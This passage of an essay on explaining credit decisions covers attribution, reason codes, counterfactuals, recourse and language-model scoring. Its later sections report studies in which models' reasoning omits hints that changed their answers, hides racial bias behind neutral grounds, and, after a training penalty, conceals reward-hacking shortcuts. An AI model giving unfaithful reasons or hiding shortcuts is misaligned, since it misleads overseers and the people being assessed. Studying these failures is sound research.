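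Someone who knows only that she has moved should expect her score to be 620, because movers have usually missed a payment. This calculation therefore attributes 15 of the 50 lost points to the house move and 35 to the missed payment, even though moving house can't change anyone's score. If the calculation breaks the link between moving and missing payments, it attributes all 50 points to the missed payment.

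For an adverse action notice, the lender has to break the links, because the commentary allows lenders to name only factors they actually scored. "House move" would be a false reason here. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise recommends breaking the links for applicants who want to know about the model, and keeping them for scientists who want to learn about the world. Keeping them might also help an investigator. If a model never uses ethnicity but ethnicity still gets −15, the inputs it does use must carry information about ethnicity. But keeping the links requires estimating how all the inputs vary together, which is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. The explanation then depends on a second model that could also be wrong.

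Lenders can avoid the worst of the impossible combinations of inputs by treating linked inputs as one. If the two records of late payment change together, the applicant gets −100 for "late payments" and the calculation never uses the meaningless score. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) proposes comparing a refused applicant with a real accepted one and dividing the difference between their scores exactly among the model's trees. This method needs no made-up applicants, but a single tree can use several inputs, so someone still has to turn the result into reasons an applicant can understand.

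### Turning contributions into reason codes

Applicants don't normally receive these numbers. American lenders translate them into reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of employment". *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview by the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, explains that lenders group related inputs and assign each group to a code, partly to protect their methods and partly because the names of individual inputs would mean little to most people.

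With a large model, grouping can change which reasons come first. Suppose that a model has six separate inputs for late payments and that each costs an applicant 12 points. She also loses 25 points for card use, 20 for enquiries, 18 for the age of her accounts and 15 for a new loan. A list of the four largest single inputs would not mention late payments. Grouped together, they cost her 72 points and come first. (Adding up the single contributions is itself a shortcut. If the inputs interact, switching the whole group at once can give a different total.)

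Grouping also hides information. A code for card use does not show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low, and a list of separate codes does not show how factors combine. FinRegLab gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments indicate a much greater risk when the borrower still owes $200,000 than when they owe $50,000. A notice that included the combination would be more accurate, but FinRegLab warns that borrowers might respond by paying down the mortgage while falling behind on other loans. That seems a weak reason to leave the combination out, because the notice could include a sentence advising against this.

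Language models can now write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the SHAP values for a case from a well-known set of German loan records. The resulting text tells the applicant that the main reason for the refusal was the 48-month term, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The study rates the text as fully faithful because it correctly reproduces the values, directions and order of the contributions. This rating checks the text only against the SHAP values, so it would not reveal a badly chosen baseline.

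### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford's business school had already tested whether such tools pick out the right inputs. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports on the evaluation. The researchers used the credit records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, and built four models to predict serious payment problems within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. The two complex ones, a set of boosted trees and a larger neural network, used 652.

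The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants whom the boosted trees rated as more than 10 per cent likely to default, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies named the four inputs that had counted most against each applicant, and the researchers did the same with four versions of free software. Six of these nine sets of results used SHAP and three used LIME.

Nobody knew the correct answers for the complex models, so Blattner and colleagues designed two indirect tests of fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should refuse that person too. In the second, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and ran the model again. They compared the results with those for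 four inputs chosen at random.

| Complex models, average results | Best SHAP group | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted default risk, in percentage points | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Refused applicants whom the model now accepted | 13% | 3% | 2% |

The four SHAP entries in the best group ranked inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk. The other two SHAP entries ranked them by size of effect alone, whether they had helped or harmed the applicant, and did worse on the test with similar applicants. This is unsurprising, because such a ranking can list a long and spotless credit history as a reason for refusal. Two of the three LIME entries also ranked by size alone, which may account for part of LIME's poor result. On the logistic regression, LIME beat the best SHAP group on the test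 that changed the inputs, with 16 per cent of refused applicants accepted compared with 9 per cent, perhaps because LIME fits a weighted sum and logistic regression is built on one.

Even the best entries explained only a small part of a complex model. Changing four of the 652 inputs still left at least 85 per cent of the refused applicants below the approval threshold. This supports grouping inputs, because a code that covers 20 related inputs describes more of the model than any one of them does. FinRegLab could not test grouping because the credit bureau that supplied the data had hidden the names of some inputs, and few of the companies offered to translate inputs into codes. The evaluation is now mainly useful for its method, which a regulator with access to a model could repeat on current tools.

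### What counts as a principal reason

More recent research has moved from whether the tools work to which question they should be used to answer. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo method, and Burakov measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees on them and refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They sorted the inputs into six groups, such as card use and late payments, and compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They repeated this in five separate simulations.

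Sudjianto and Burakov picked the 50 people either at random or by how closely they resembled the applicant in the model's trees. Switching methods changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Because the data were simulated, they also knew the true risk formula, and using it in place of the trained model changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent. A lender with a nearly perfect model could therefore still give about a third of refused applicants a different main reason depending on how it picked the 50 people, a choice the applicants never see.

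One applicant, chosen because switching the comparison group made such a large difference, had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of her card limit. When she was compared with people picked at random, late payments were by far the largest contribution, because only about half of that group had ever paid late and their average card use was also 53 per cent. When she was compared with people who resembled her, card use was the largest, because all of them had paid late but they used only 27 per cent of their limits. The random group is closer to the CFPB's comparison with everyone who barely passed. The similar group may be more useful to her, because it points to the card debt, which she can still reduce.

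With the random group, the age of her credit file also ranked second among the reasons against her, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulated risk formula was deliberately odd in treating new files as safer for people with high card use. But US notices need not state whether a value was too high or too low, so a lender could truthfully write "length of credit history", and she would probably conclude that 24 years was too short.

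Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask which of these choices the law can justify. They examine the Wells Fargo method, for which the bank later filed a patent application. They argue that the baseline should be close to the line between approval and refusal, because a notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and to show where the applicant fell short. Wells Fargo's published illustration instead used a favourable profile, better than about three quarters of people on each input.

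They find the law much less clear about joint effects. Suppose that a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk on the model's scale, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and card use, so a notice that gives the two largest reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of her card use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

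Ranking inputs by the effect of removing each one would solve this problem but create another. If a lender penalizes anyone who has at least one of two problems, an applicant with both keeps the penalty when either is removed, so neither would seem to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender could cover both situations by calculating both the Shapley values and the effect of removing each factor, then naming any factor that ranks high on either list. In their example, this would mean naming all four factors, as many as a US notice normally contains.

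## Telling a person what would have changed the result

A lender can also explain a refusal without dividing the score, by telling the applicant what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in general. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. They hoped these explanations would help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time. They wanted companies to give the explanations on request, even for favourable decisions.

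### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a program leaves the scoring model as it is and looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that gives the other result. Wachter and colleagues express the search as a formula. The program picks the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score she needs. The first part grows as the new score moves away from y′. The second part, d, is the distance between the real and altered data. The number λ is the weight on the first part, and the program keeps raising it and searching again until the new score is close enough to y′.

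Measuring the distance requires a common scale, because incomes differ by thousands of dollars and time in a job by a few years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median of people's distances from the median. If five people earn 20, 25, 30, 40 and 70 thousand dollars, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 40, and the MAD is 10. A $5,000 raise is half the MAD, so it counts as 0.5. This measure tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

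The choice of distance can determine whether the answer makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, a distance that ignored the inputs' different scales produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. The MAD version left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4. For both black students in the published examples, the explanation also changed their race to white, which showed that the model predicted lower marks for them because of their race.

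The MAD formula does not work for many yes/no inputs. If fewer than half of applicants have missed a payment, the median and the MAD are both 0, so the formula divides by zero. A developer needs another rule for these inputs, such as counting each changed answer as one.

### Which change to report

Under that rule, the invented lender's refused applicant has two equally good counterfactuals. Removing either the missed payment or the high card balance would have brought her score to 650, above the cut-off, while removing the house move would not have been enough. The formula gives no basis for choosing between the first two, so the lender decides which one to tell her.

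Lenders may have their own reasons for preferring one answer. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a refused applicant could often qualify for several loans at different interest rates. A lender could tell her how to get the most profitable one, and she might never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper loan. Huang and Grote call picking the counterfactuals that suit the company "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from other researchers.

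Even a well-meaning lender faces a conflict, because the counterfactuals that give an applicant useful advice differ from those that reveal discrimination. Useful advice is limited to things the applicant can change, which excludes most forbidden inputs, such as race. A program that lists only changes the applicant could make will therefore not reveal that the applicant would have been approved if they had been white.

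Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. For a model with 30 yes/no inputs, a program can check every change to a single input by running the model only 30 times, so computing time is a poor excuse for reporting just one counterfactual.

### When the advice fails

Counterfactuals often read like advice, but Barocas and colleagues show that the advice works only under several conditions. One is that a change in the data has to correspond to something a person can do. "Increase your income by $5,000" could mean finding another job, asking for a raise or working longer hours. Some changes make no sense as actions. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) includes a computer-generated list of changes for a 28-year-old, one of which is having one more payment 60 to 89 days late.

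The distance measure also applies the same scale to every applicant. Suppose an applicant would be approved with either $6,000 more income or one more year in his job. On a scale based on one lender's records, $5,000 equals one year, so the raise counts as 1.2 years and the lender reports the extra year as the smaller change. On another lender's scale, $10,000 equals one year, so the raise counts as 0.6 years and the lender reports the raise. Neither scale reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to get a raise.

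Changing one input can also change others. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and five for every year in the current job, and requires 70. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in his job for three years has 60 points, and the lender tells him that $10,000 more income would have been enough. He finds a job that pays $57,000, but his years in the job drop to zero, so he now has 57 points. If he had stayed for another year and got a raise of $5,000, he would have had exactly 70. The lender didn't mention time in the job, so he had no reason to think that leaving would lower his score.

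The model and the cut-off also have to stay the same until the applicant reapplies, but lenders routinely retrain their models. If the invented lender raises its cut-off from 620 to 670 while the refused applicant is paying down her card, she will reach the promised 650 and be refused again.

A change that raises a score can also lower it if taken too far, though people tend to assume otherwise. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years and gives lower scores to those who have stayed for five or more. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want companies to state the limits of their advice. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit records, advises the applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It adds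 that saving more is fine, but that opening a checking account or changing jobs could undo the benefit. An applicant could use such a card to plan, and a company that could not fill one in would learn that its advice was unreliable.

### Explaining the past and promising the future

The statement "With a lower card balance, you would have scored 650 on 3 March" stays true whatever the lender does later, whereas "Lower your balance and we will lend to you" is a promise about a future decision. If a lender writes "To get a loan, lower your balance", it sounds like a promise even if the lender only means to explain the refusal.

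Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could agree by contract to give the person the better result if the person makes the change within a set time. It could also keep using the old model for that person. Either would put the risk of a recession or a retrained model on the lender, which is better able to bear it than the applicant. A lender that won't promise either should at least say that its rules may change.

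### Recourse

Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. Their program searches only for changes the person could make, which excludes becoming younger, and lists them in what they call a "flipset". In one invented example, a refused applicant could reverse the decision by cutting her credit cards from five to three, reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

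For models that add up weighted inputs, the program can also prove that a person has no way to be accepted. Ustun and colleagues tested this on the records of 30,000 credit card customers by training several versions of a model, some with fewer inputs. The versions were about equally accurate, but some left people with no way to be accepted. The cause was an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which a person can't change. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would give those people a way to be accepted.

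They also measured how hard the changes were. In a second experiment, with data on 150,000 people, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The typical refused young adult then had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles to be accepted, compared with 14 when the training data included young people. (Someone who goes from the middle of the population to ahead of 64 per cent of it has moved 14 percentiles.) A regulator could ask a lender how many refused applicants have no recourse and how far the others would have to move.

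Good advice also depends on how changing one factor affects others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Under a counterfactual that treats salary and savings as independent, she would need to raise her salary to $100,000 or her savings to $30,000. But if she saves 30 per cent of her salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, instead of $25,000, because it also adds $3,000 to her savings (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

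Karimi and colleagues would therefore look for the action that takes the least effort, accounting for its effects on other inputs, instead of the nearest set of data. Those effects are hard to know. If the applicant has to spend her whole raise on a sick parent, she reaches only $210,000 and the lender refuses her again.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately did not model causes, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. They also argue that it is sensible to treat inputs as independent when someone is checking their data for mistakes. They are right, since correcting a wrongly recorded salary does not change a person's savings. But a lender needs causal knowledge to give advice about the future.

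### Why companies and courts like counterfactuals

A company can produce a counterfactual for almost any model by running it with different inputs, without disclosing its formula. It can keep using a complicated model, and keep most of the details secret, while still giving the applicant a sentence she understands. This helps explain why the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested counterfactuals in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

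Ustun and colleagues propose adding flipsets, which list changes that would reverse a decision, to American adverse action notices. This would make vague notices more useful, but a counterfactual is a poor substitute for the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant loses 90 points for a short credit history and 10 for a recent enquiry, and misses the cut-off by eight. The lender can truthfully write that she would have got the loan without the enquiry, but she will not learn that she lost nine times as many points for her credit history. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around easy changes can hide how far a decision depended on something the person cannot change.

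Wachter and colleagues also accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to test a model for racial bias, so regulators still need access to the model.

### Copying a model from its explanations

A single counterfactual can reveal a model's whole rule. Suppose the lender that requires $225,000 tells its applicant that the nearest acceptable data, measured in a straight line, are a salary of $75,962 and savings of $29,808. These are increases of $962 and $4,808. The second is five times the first because the shortest route to the cut-off changes each input in proportion to its weight. A rival who sees this explanation can therefore work out that savings count five times as much as salary, then add $75,962 to five times $29,808 to get the cut-off of about $225,000.

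To protect itself, the lender could report only the savings needed, $30,000, but a rival could still work out the same rule from a second letter. If the lender tells another applicant, who earns $50,000, that she needs $35,000, the rival can see that someone who earns $25,000 less needs $5,000 more in savings. With more inputs, the rival needs roughly one such letter for each.

More complicated models can also be copied. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that someone who can obtain the nearest counterfactuals can efficiently copy decision trees and models made of many trees. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) describes earlier work that used counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees exactly. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, reports that attackers need fewer queries when they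 receive explanations as well as predictions.

This makes it harder to stop companies from choosing the most convenient counterfactual. Like Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote would let people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. Seven questions would be enough to learn how the invented lender's model treats all eight kinds of applicant. If a model had hundreds of trees, a few questions from one person would reveal little, but a competitor could pool the answers given to thousands of people. A lender can reasonably limit the number of questions and look for signs of bulk copying, but the risk of copying is a weak reason to refuse one applicant a second answer.

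### Changing the data without changing the risk

As with SCHUFA's published points, people can also follow the advice without becoming any more likely to repay. The invented lender scores an applicant 100 points lower if her card balance is above half her limit. She can gain those points by paying off some of the debt or by getting the card company to raise her limit.

Suppose the lender tells 600 refused applicants that a lower balance relative to their credit limit would have been enough. Half of them pay off debt, and their risk of default falls from 30 to 10 per cent. The other half get a higher limit instead, and their risk stays at 30 per cent. Based on its old records, the lender expects 60 of the 600 to default, but 120 do. When it retrains its model, a low balance will count for less, and the people who paid off debt will lose some of the benefit.

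*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, 2026) models how people respond to advice and how their responses affect repayment. Advice that ignores causes can lead to large changes in behaviour that don't help anyone repay, such as opening dummy credit card accounts. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the score. The lender could apply this by advising people to pay off debt and measuring the debt itself as well as its share of the credit limit.

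### What user studies have found

Researchers have invented many ways to generate counterfactuals but have rarely tested them on people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7 per cent of papers proposing such methods include any user evaluation.

In their own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI system. One group got no explanation, another got scores for how important each input was, a third got single counterfactuals, and a fourth got counterfactuals that gave a range of values. Only the people who saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the group with no explanation, although the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The participants then guessed what the AI would predict for other houses, and no group did better than the rest. This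 second task is closer to what a refused applicant needs, since she wants to know how the lender's model will treat her after she changes something.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people play loan officers and decide eight applications each. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations but made more accurate decisions with them. When the AI was right, counterfactuals made people more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort. These results are encouraging for banks that want to help their staff, but we can learn little from them about applicants, who see only their own case and may need to show that the AI was wrong.

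In another study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. An explanation can score well on both and still omit the fact that would expose a mistake. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes knowing why a lender refused a loan from being able to challenge the refusal.

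None of the three experiments asked people to contest a decision about themselves. A better test would give each participant a loan refusal based on a file with one wrong entry, such as an income that is too low. One group would get a counterfactual about income, another a counterfactual about a different input, and a third the file itself. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the mistake. If Huang and Grote are right that it is easier to show people their records, the third group would do best.

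## When the score comes from a language model

Attribution methods and counterfactual searches usually work on a fixed list of inputs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes text instead. A lender can paste in a whole application, including bank statements and a covering letter, and ask for a score out of 1,000 with a one-sentence explanation. The explanation will usually read well, but it may not describe what produced the score.

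Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with such a system. It gives an applicant 540 points, below the cut-off of 620, and writes, "The recent missed payment and high card balance suggest financial strain." Both facts are in her file. But the college she names in her letter might have lowered her score more than either, and the system could still have written the same sentence.

### Where language models rate people

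Hiring is the best-documented use of language models for scoring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) name two recruitment start-ups that use them, Mercor and Paradox, valued at $2 billion and $1.5 billion. They add that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have deployed similar systems.

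PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A tool that drafts memos probably contains a language model, but the score may come from an ordinary statistical model. Documented cases involving people who claim benefits or insurance are harder to find.

Anyone who demands reasons for a score should ask whether the language model produced the score or only wrote the letter explaining it. If the model only turned SHAP values into sentences, an examiner can compare the letter with those values. If it produced the score, there may be no such values to compare the letter with.

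### Whether the written reason counts as the logic

The laws on disclosure apply no matter who or what wrote the explanation. A lender that copies the system's sentence into a refusal letter adopts it as its own statement and is responsible for its truth. A sentence that leaves out the most important factor breaks ECOA's rule on principal reasons. It probably also fails the "actually applied" test of the Court of Justice of the European Union, even if it sounds sensible.

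A German lender would also struggle to comply with section 37a of the data protection act. A language model has no list of weights from which the lender could pick out the most important. The section also bans the use of names and address data, which are in every application unless someone removes them first.

Under Colorado's new act, a human reviewer must understand the principal factors behind the output, and employers will be tempted to give the reviewer whatever explanation the system wrote. If that explanation is wrong, the reviewer will be checking the decision against a false account of how it was made.

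New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) notes. These audits compare results between groups, so a well-written reason for a score does not affect their findings.

In Europe, an applicant could also ask for the text a system wrote about her application, though she would have no assurance that it was true. The Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data, so a system's written comments on a loan application are probably the applicant's personal data too.

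### Reasons written after the score and before it

A language model produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. If the score comes first, the reason written after it cannot have influenced the score. The model is continuing a document that already contains an application and a low score, and the most likely continuation mentions the application's weak points. An examiner can test this by entering a false score of 540 for a strong applicant and asking the system to explain it. If the system writes a fluent reason for that score too, its reasons are poor evidence of how it scores.

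Developers can instead have the model write its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before the score. This reasoning can affect the score, because the model computes the score from both the reasoning and the application. But the name of a college in the application can still lower the score directly, without appearing in the reasoning, or lead the model to write harsher reasoning about the card balance.

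Asking a language model for reasons may change the score it gives. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in résumé screening, therefore runs each test with two prompts, one asking only for a verdict or score and the other asking for two or three sentences of explanation first. A regulator that orders a lender to add written reasons should repeat any bias tests afterwards, because the system may now score applicants differently.

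A lender may not even have the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could supply the full text or a summary, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A summary is also generated text, and it can omit parts of the full reasoning. A regulator that wants the full reasoning may have to ask the vendor.

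### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers test a model's written reasoning by asking the model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the figure was 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is complete.

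Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In 69.7 per cent of these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by another language model. The rate varied with the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

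| What the hint told the model | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The hints at the top of the table resemble information in lenders' files. A loan officer's note that an applicant "seems risky to me", or an earlier version of the system's refusal of the same person, could lower the new score without appearing in the reasoning.

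These rates are rough. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning left out the cause of about one changed answer in six.

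A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a lender that saves only the final answer may discard the more informative text.

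More encouragingly, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that models trained to reason at length mention such influences significantly more often than other models do. Other researchers whom Young cites argue that reasoning can help an overseer even if it does not match the computation exactly. That seems right for an examiner, who can investigate further if the reasoning mentions an applicant's college. But the lack of such a mention is very weak evidence that the college did not affect the score.

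### Hidden bias in résumé screening

Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring, which is closer to real decisions than exam hints are. They gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as the candidate's name, and told the models not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

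Removing names would not have solved the problem, because the models could also infer race from a candidate's college. The written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds throughout, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias. A rejected candidate who received that text as an explanation would have been misled.

### A penalty on the wrong text

An accident at Google shows how training can make a model's written reasoning less candid. During training, a program grades a model's work and adjusts the model to make highly graded behaviour more common. Models sometimes learn to earn good grades without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers penalise reward hacking, and in one small training run Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

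According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

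Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the signs suggest, then for every 112 shortcuts that went unmentioned at the start, about 459 did at the end. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often released models conceal shortcuts. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026).

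A regulator could cause the same thing indirectly. Suppose it reviews refusal letters and criticises every lender whose letters give an odd reason, such as an applicant's college. The lenders pass the criticism on to their vendor, which trains the system to avoid such letters. A year later, the letters no longer mention the college, but the system still deducts as many points for it as before. The regulator has rewarded reasons that sound acceptable and lost its easiest way of finding unacceptable ones.

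Grading only the letters, and not the reasoning, might not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same model writes both, so pressure on one can change the other. The regulator can't ignore a letter that reveals discrimination, but it can base the penalty on how much changing the college changes the score, and forbid vendors to train on whether the letters mention the college, so that a lender gains nothing by hiding the reason.

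### Scores without visible reasoning

Written reasoning may also become less informative because models need it less. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people oversee advanced models are weakening, some faster than expected. In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve maths problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the hardest problems models could solve this way were once those that take a strong student about six minutes, and are now those that take about 40 minutes.

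OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better basic training and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow. It also finds that later training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) treated models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring.

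Assessing one loan application is probably easier than solving a 40-minute maths problem. A current model could well reach a score before writing anything, and its written reasoning would then be much like a reason written after the decision.

### Looking inside the model

The remaining source of evidence is the model's internal computation. As a language model processes text, it calculates many thousands of numbers at each step. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. A *feature* is a pattern in them that corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or a request for medical advice. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that carries out part of a computation. An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows, for one text, which features were active and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output.

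Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in 2025 to study how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features approximated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not what the graph showed.

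Internal evidence can therefore contradict a self-written reason in a way that reading the reason cannot. But the Anthropic researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the texts they tried. Interpreting a graph could take a few hours even for a text of a few dozen words, and a loan application can run to thousands. The graphs also describe a simplified substitute for the model, so part of the model's computation remains unexplained. Free tools for drawing the graphs have since appeared, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concluded that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

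A simpler technique already works for questions about groups. Karvonen and Marks recorded a model's internal numbers for texts that differed only in signals of race, averaged them for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a kind of scale on which the two groups differ. If one group averaged 3 on this scale and the other 7, the researchers would set every candidate to the midpoint, 5, while the model ran. They did the same for sex. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent, and the models' scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by between almost nothing and 3.7 per cent.

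The edit also reduced the bias caused by naming a college, although the researchers had found the race direction in unrelated texts. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the college's prestige. A regulator could use evidence like this against an employer if the vendor gave the regulator access to the model's internals.

Internal evidence would be much less useful in a notice to one applicant. Suppose a graph shows that a feature labelled "financial trouble" lowered her score. Researchers chose that label after looking at texts that activate the feature, and it may also respond to the names of poor neighbourhoods. She needs to know which line of her application activated it. Even if the graph traces the feature back to a payday loan in her bank statement, the lender would have to delete the loan and run the system again to be sure. That second run would supply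 the reason without the graph. For now, the main use of internal evidence in individual cases is to suggest what to delete.

### Testing with altered applications

The lender can delete items from an application and rescore it without looking inside the model. It keeps the model version, instructions and settings fixed and changes one item at a time. A language model can give the same text different scores, so the lender should score each version of the application several times. The invented lender scores each version 20 times for its refused applicant, whose scores now vary slightly around 540.

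| Version of her application | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 542 | |
| No missed payment | 610 | +68 |
| Card balance below half the limit | 570 | +28 |
| No house move | 541 | −1 |
| Another college of similar standing | 640 | +98 |

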